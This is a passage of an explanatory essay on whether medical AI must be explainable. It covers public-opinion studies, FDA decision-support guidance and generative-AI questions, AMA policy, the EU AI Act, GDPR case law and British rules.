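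Their reason is procedural fairness. A biopsy can show whether a cancer diagnosis was right, but no test can show whether the machine should go to the sickest patient, the youngest or the one who has waited longest. People who disagree about that can still accept the result if they know the rule beforehand and can see that it applies to everyone. A post hoc explanation comes too late for this, and it might give two refused patients reasons that don't reflect a common rule.

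Choosing a readable rule over a more accurate black box can do serious harm. Suppose there are 50 machines. With the black box, 45 go to the patients with the worst kidney damage, compared with 43 under the rule. So choosing the rule means two more machines go to people who need them less, and two sicker patients go without.

Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that justice demands explainable tools. Da Silva argues that patients are owed good reasons for a decision and opportunities to challenge it, and that a hospital can often provide both without an explainable tool. Blackman and Veerapen think that patients keep their right to appeal as long as a person makes the decision and treats the black box as one source of information.

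A hospital could also combine the two approaches. A black box would estimate kidney damage, and a published rule would set each patient's place in the queue from that estimate, age and waiting time. Everyone could examine and debate the rule, while the hospital tested the estimate as it would a blood test. This would answer most of Babic and colleagues' concern, because the contested value judgments are in the rule. But a patient who missed the cut-off by one point could only ask for a new measurement, since nobody could tell her why the estimate was so low. The hospital would also have to check that the estimate was equally accurate for different groups, because the Obermeyer case began with a plausible measure of need.

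### What do patients and the public choose?

Both sides make claims on patients' behalf, and a few researchers have asked the public directly. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues assembled two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared more accurate AI systems with less accurate ones that explained their decisions better. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. Jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of decisions on people's lives and the efficiency of services, while those who favoured explanations said these could help people learn and improve their prospects, and made biases easier to find.

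A Danish experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Ploug, Holm and two colleagues asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between hypothetical hospital AI systems that differed in six features. Whether a physician had final responsibility mattered most, accounting for 46.8% of the total weight in their choices. Explanation accounted for 27.3% and testing for discrimination for 14.8%, which left about 11% for accuracy and the other two features combined. Gerdes cites this research as evidence that people demand explainable AI in health care.

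The results conflict less than they appear to. The jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanations, whereas the Danes compared options that combined six features. In that kind of experiment, a feature affects people's choices more when the options differ more in it, so accuracy will have little effect if all the systems seem accurate enough. The jurors also had days to question experts and argue with one another, while the Danes answered a questionnaire.

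In seven studies with about 2,500 participants, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people valued interpretability, especially when stakes were high and resources scarce. When participants had to trade it against accuracy, they put accuracy first, even under those conditions. Blackman and Veerapen also report evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones.

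Other surveys measure which explanations people like. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study with clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the result to change. These findings are useful to designers, but they don't show that patients would accept more missed diagnoses in exchange for explanations.

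The jurors' choice about kidneys challenges the view of Babic and colleagues, because it concerned the kind of rationing for which they would sacrifice accuracy. The result shows that informed members of the public don't all think rationing calls for an interpretable model. But thirty-six people can't settle what is fair, and a majority may be too ready to accept a system that treats a minority badly. The feature that mattered most to the Danes was a physician with final responsibility, and a hospital can provide that with a black box.

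## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain all allow hospitals to use black-box AI. They differ over what developers must tell users and who is entitled to reasons for an individual output. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, asks for more than any of these regulators, but its policies are not law.

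### The American exemption for advice a doctor can check

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device in the United States, and the FDA regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on who qualifies. A product must meet four criteria:

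1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional. Advice to patients does not qualify.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not "rely primarily" on them.

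The FDA classifies software that meets all four criteria as "non-device" decision support and does not regulate it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software that fails any of the four criteria is classified as a device.

The fourth criterion mainly determines whether the doctor or the FDA checks the software's advice. If the doctor can check it, the FDA does not review the product. If she can't, the maker has to take the product through device review, where the FDA considers evidence of performance, although for most AI devices that evidence has not included a trial. A maker can therefore still sell an opaque product without first making it understandable.

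The fourth criterion makes no difference for much of clinical AI. The software in the Swedish mammography trial, for example, analyzes images, so it would be a device in the United States no matter how explainable it was.

### What the FDA accepts as a reviewable basis

The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the full guidance in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers do four things:

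- State the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- List the inputs in plain language, with their relevance and how good the data need to be.
- Describe how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether it suits her patients.
- Show relevant facts about the individual patient with each output, and point out missing or unexpected values.

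Only the last of these concerns an individual output. The rest is close to what London and other defenders of validated black boxes would want a doctor to know. The FDA does not automatically exclude complex models. It lists AI techniques among the methods a developer may summarise, and it asks for the same plain-language background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

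The FDA's examples show that a good summary of the testing is not enough to exempt software from regulation as a device. In one, software suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because doctors can't tell which facts it takes from the record, have no details about how the cases varied between sites or ethnic groups, and can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

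Two other examples differ mainly in what the developer discloses. Both products search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product provides the full studies, summarises the strength of each and identifies those that best match the patient, so it qualifies for the exemption. The depression product does not provide the full studies or identify which ones match the patient, so it is a device. The FDA wants something like the medical justification that Swartout wanted from the digitalis program. A doctor can read the matching trial and decide whether it supports the treatment.

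No such trial exists for a model that predicts risk from dozens of inputs. Its developer might instead offer a feature attribution as the list of key variables. The four recommendations do not include checking that this list reflects how the model makes its predictions, although Fan and colleagues found that some attributions are no better than random highlighting.

The criterion also depends on what the product is meant to let doctors do, and they may not do it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment could review the basis for the advice, but many seem not to have done so.

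### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software on 6 January 2026, then replaced that revision with the current version on 29 January. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, says the 2022 guidance described clinicians' review in comparatively general terms, while the new guidance is more specific about what that review means in practice.

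The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. It used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, which concerns support for a professional's judgment. It now says such software fails the fourth, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed, and that the FDA still has not said when a decision is time-critical. An article in the National Law Review notes that the old reasoning remains in at least one place, possibly by oversight.

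The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm. The sepsis alert in Henderson would fit that description even if it came from a published logistic regression that the nurse could have worked through with a calculator. Treating such an alert as a device seems right, because an explanation protects a patient only if somebody has time to check it, and the protocol in Henderson required staff to act immediately.

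The FDA has also made it easier for software to offer a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. It gives the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

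Under the exemption, a tool with clear explanations can reach patients without any regulator having checked its accuracy. The asthma rule was easy to read, but someone still had to notice that it was dangerous. The FDA recommends, but does not require, that developers of exempt software show doctors their validation results, and a busy doctor is less likely to catch a problem than a reviewer whose job is to read such results.

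### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, neither proposes nor changes any policy. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the American market yet uses generative AI for a regulated function.

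Evaluation of device software has traditionally relied on extensive testing with a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, quotes the FDA as saying in the paper that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Testing alone may therefore not be enough for a chatbot, which can receive any question, whereas a mammography program always receives a mammogram and returns a score.

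The FDA has not responded by demanding explanations. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid that rates a product's risk by how far the product directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA keeps its familiar tools of performance testing before sale, clinical validation and monitoring afterwards, but asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring later. London also wanted hospitals to keep auditing, but in addition to trials.

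The paper also addresses secrecy, since most medical chatbots will run on a general model owned by another company. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, but the model's owner could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA for device makers to cite. The FDA could then see some information that doctors cannot.

Covington points out that the paper does not settle which generative AI products are devices, so it is unclear whether a language model's written reasons can count as "the basis" of its advice. If they can, a fluent justification that had no influence on the answer might help a product avoid review. The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice, and the AMA has called for risk-based oversight. Formal rules may take years, since the FDA published its first discussion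 paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later.

### The American Medical Association

Of these bodies, the AMA has made the clearest statement in favour of explanations. Its House of Delegates declared in June 2025 that explainable AI with data on safety and efficacy "should be the expected form of AI tools for clinical applications" (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*). Exceptions "should be rare and justified", and an exempted tool still needs safety and efficacy data before anyone adopts or approves it.

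The AMA's policy requires supporters of a black box to show why it deserves an exception, whereas London puts the burden of proof on those who prefer a simpler model. But the two agree about trials. The AMA says that explainability should not be "a substitute for other means of establishing safety and efficacy", and it includes randomised trials among those means. Its position is closest to that of Cinà and colleagues, who want both explainability and trials.

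The council report behind the policy argues that an unexplained output takes the clinician's training and expertise out of the decision. According to the AMA, the report says that the clinician receives information she may feel compelled to act on, without knowing where it came from or being able to assess its accuracy. The claim about accuracy is overstated, because a doctor who has a tool's error rates can assess its accuracy in general, though she has no way to tell whether a particular output is wrong.

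To count as explainable under the policy, a tool must give an explanation of how it reached its output that is "interpretable and actionable by a qualified human". Only independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, may judge whether a tool meets this standard. A company's wish to protect its intellectual property does not outweigh the need for an explanation.

Outside judges are a good idea, since companies have an interest in calling their products explainable. The definition is weak because a SHAP chart can be easy to read and act on while misrepresenting the model. Judges who applied only those two criteria would approve it, so they would also need to test whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. The policy also doesn't specify what justifies an exception. The Swedish mammography software marks suspicious spots without explaining why, so it would probably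 need an exception, and its randomised trial would be an excellent reason to grant one.

In June 2026 the delegates added several policies, which Henry (2026) describes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. For tools that advise doctors, the AMA will promote transparency and explainability so that physicians have "sufficient information to make sound clinical decisions". Depending on the tool, this may include the sources of the data and a grade for the strength of the medical evidence. A doctor can check these without knowing how the model works, much like the studies in the FDA's cancer example.

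The AMA is stricter with insurers that use AI to refuse payment. It wants laws that entitle the doctor and patient to the "specific clinical logic", the sources and the version history of the tool behind a refusal. It also wants audits at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines. It opposes letting autonomous systems replace a physician's review in these decisions. The stricter standard makes sense for the reason Babic and colleagues gave about dialysis machines. No medical test, such as a biopsy, can show whether an insurer should have paid, so a patient who wants to dispute a refusal needs to know the rule behind it.

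For AI that acts partly or wholly by itself, such as software that renews prescriptions, the AMA asks for "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy" and for a treating physician to direct its use. It does not ask for reasons for each decision, which is surprising because no doctor has reviewed the output first. Blackman and Veerapen reject only this kind of black box. *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* announces a newer policy that distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine.

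### What the EU's AI Act means by "interpret"

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats most AI that diagnoses or guides treatment as high-risk, because EU law already requires an outside body to assess such devices. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, here usually the hospital.

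The Act doesn't define "interpret". It could mean knowing what a score of 14 stands for, how often such scores are wrong and which patients they work poorly for, or it could mean knowing why a particular patient scored 14. A recital (a non-binding introductory passage) supports a demanding reading, because it says deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works".

The binding text supports the weaker reading. Article 13 lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it unsafe and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Developers must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which suggests that the law does not require every system to have this ability.

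Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Here too, the law does not require methods beyond those available. A hospital could probably meet both articles with a well-documented black box and staff trained to recognise its faults.

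Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. But it covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and ordinary diagnostic devices are high-risk under a different annex. A patient whose scan the software misread would therefore usually have no claim. Annex III does include software that classifies emergency calls, triages emergency patients or decides who is eligible for public health services. It would probably cover the Copenhagen dispatchers' software, and might cover a public hospital's system for rationing dialysis.

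The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed that date to 2 August 2028, and the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed applying the requirements to medical devices only through medical device law.

### The Court of Justice on automated decisions

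European data protection law is already in force and can require more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

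The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

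This standard is practical for a black box because a company can meet it by rerunning the model with different inputs, as Babic and colleagues recommended. The word "actually" excludes post hoc explanations that sound plausible but do not describe what was applied. But the results could still mislead a patient about her health, for example by showing that stopping insulin lowered her predicted risk of kidney disease.

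The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor who weighs an output against her own examination is making the decision herself. In 2023, however, the same court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that logic, a hospital whose staff nearly always follow a score might owe its patients an explanation. Both cases concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far they apply to medicine.

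### The British position

Britain has not settled whether clinical AI must be explainable. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 contain no specific duty to explain an algorithm's outputs. In 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles on transparency. The agencies ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as its logic "when available".

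In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care. A year later, at a conference in Boston, British and American officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, RAPS reports in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Reasons for an individual output | Information about testing and limits | Force |
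|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Recommended, including the key variables | Recommended | The criteria are law, the FDA's advice on meeting them is not |
| FDA device review | No general requirement | Central to the review | Law |
| AMA policy of 2025 | Expected, with rare exceptions | Always expected | None |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Only where the system can give them | Required | Law, for medical devices from August 2028 |
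| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, but not for most medical devices | Not covered | Law |
| GDPR | On request, for automated decisions | Not covered | Law, already in force |
| British principles | Only "when available" | Expected | None |

The rules for putting a product on the market mostly require proof of accuracy rather than explanations. The rules that require reasons mostly protect people after a decision has gone against them, which is also where the ethical case for explanations is strongest. None of the rules in the table requires an interpretable model, even where one would be just as accurate as a black box, which is the case where Rudin proposes banning black boxes.

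Developers who have to give reasons can usually choose how to generate them. The European court's ruling requires an account of what was actually applied, and the AMA wants outsiders to judge developers' claims, but neither specifies a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If an American doctor asked for the key variables, a company could respond by adding a feature attribution to the same black box, and no rule in the table would require it to run even the simple comparison with random highlighting.
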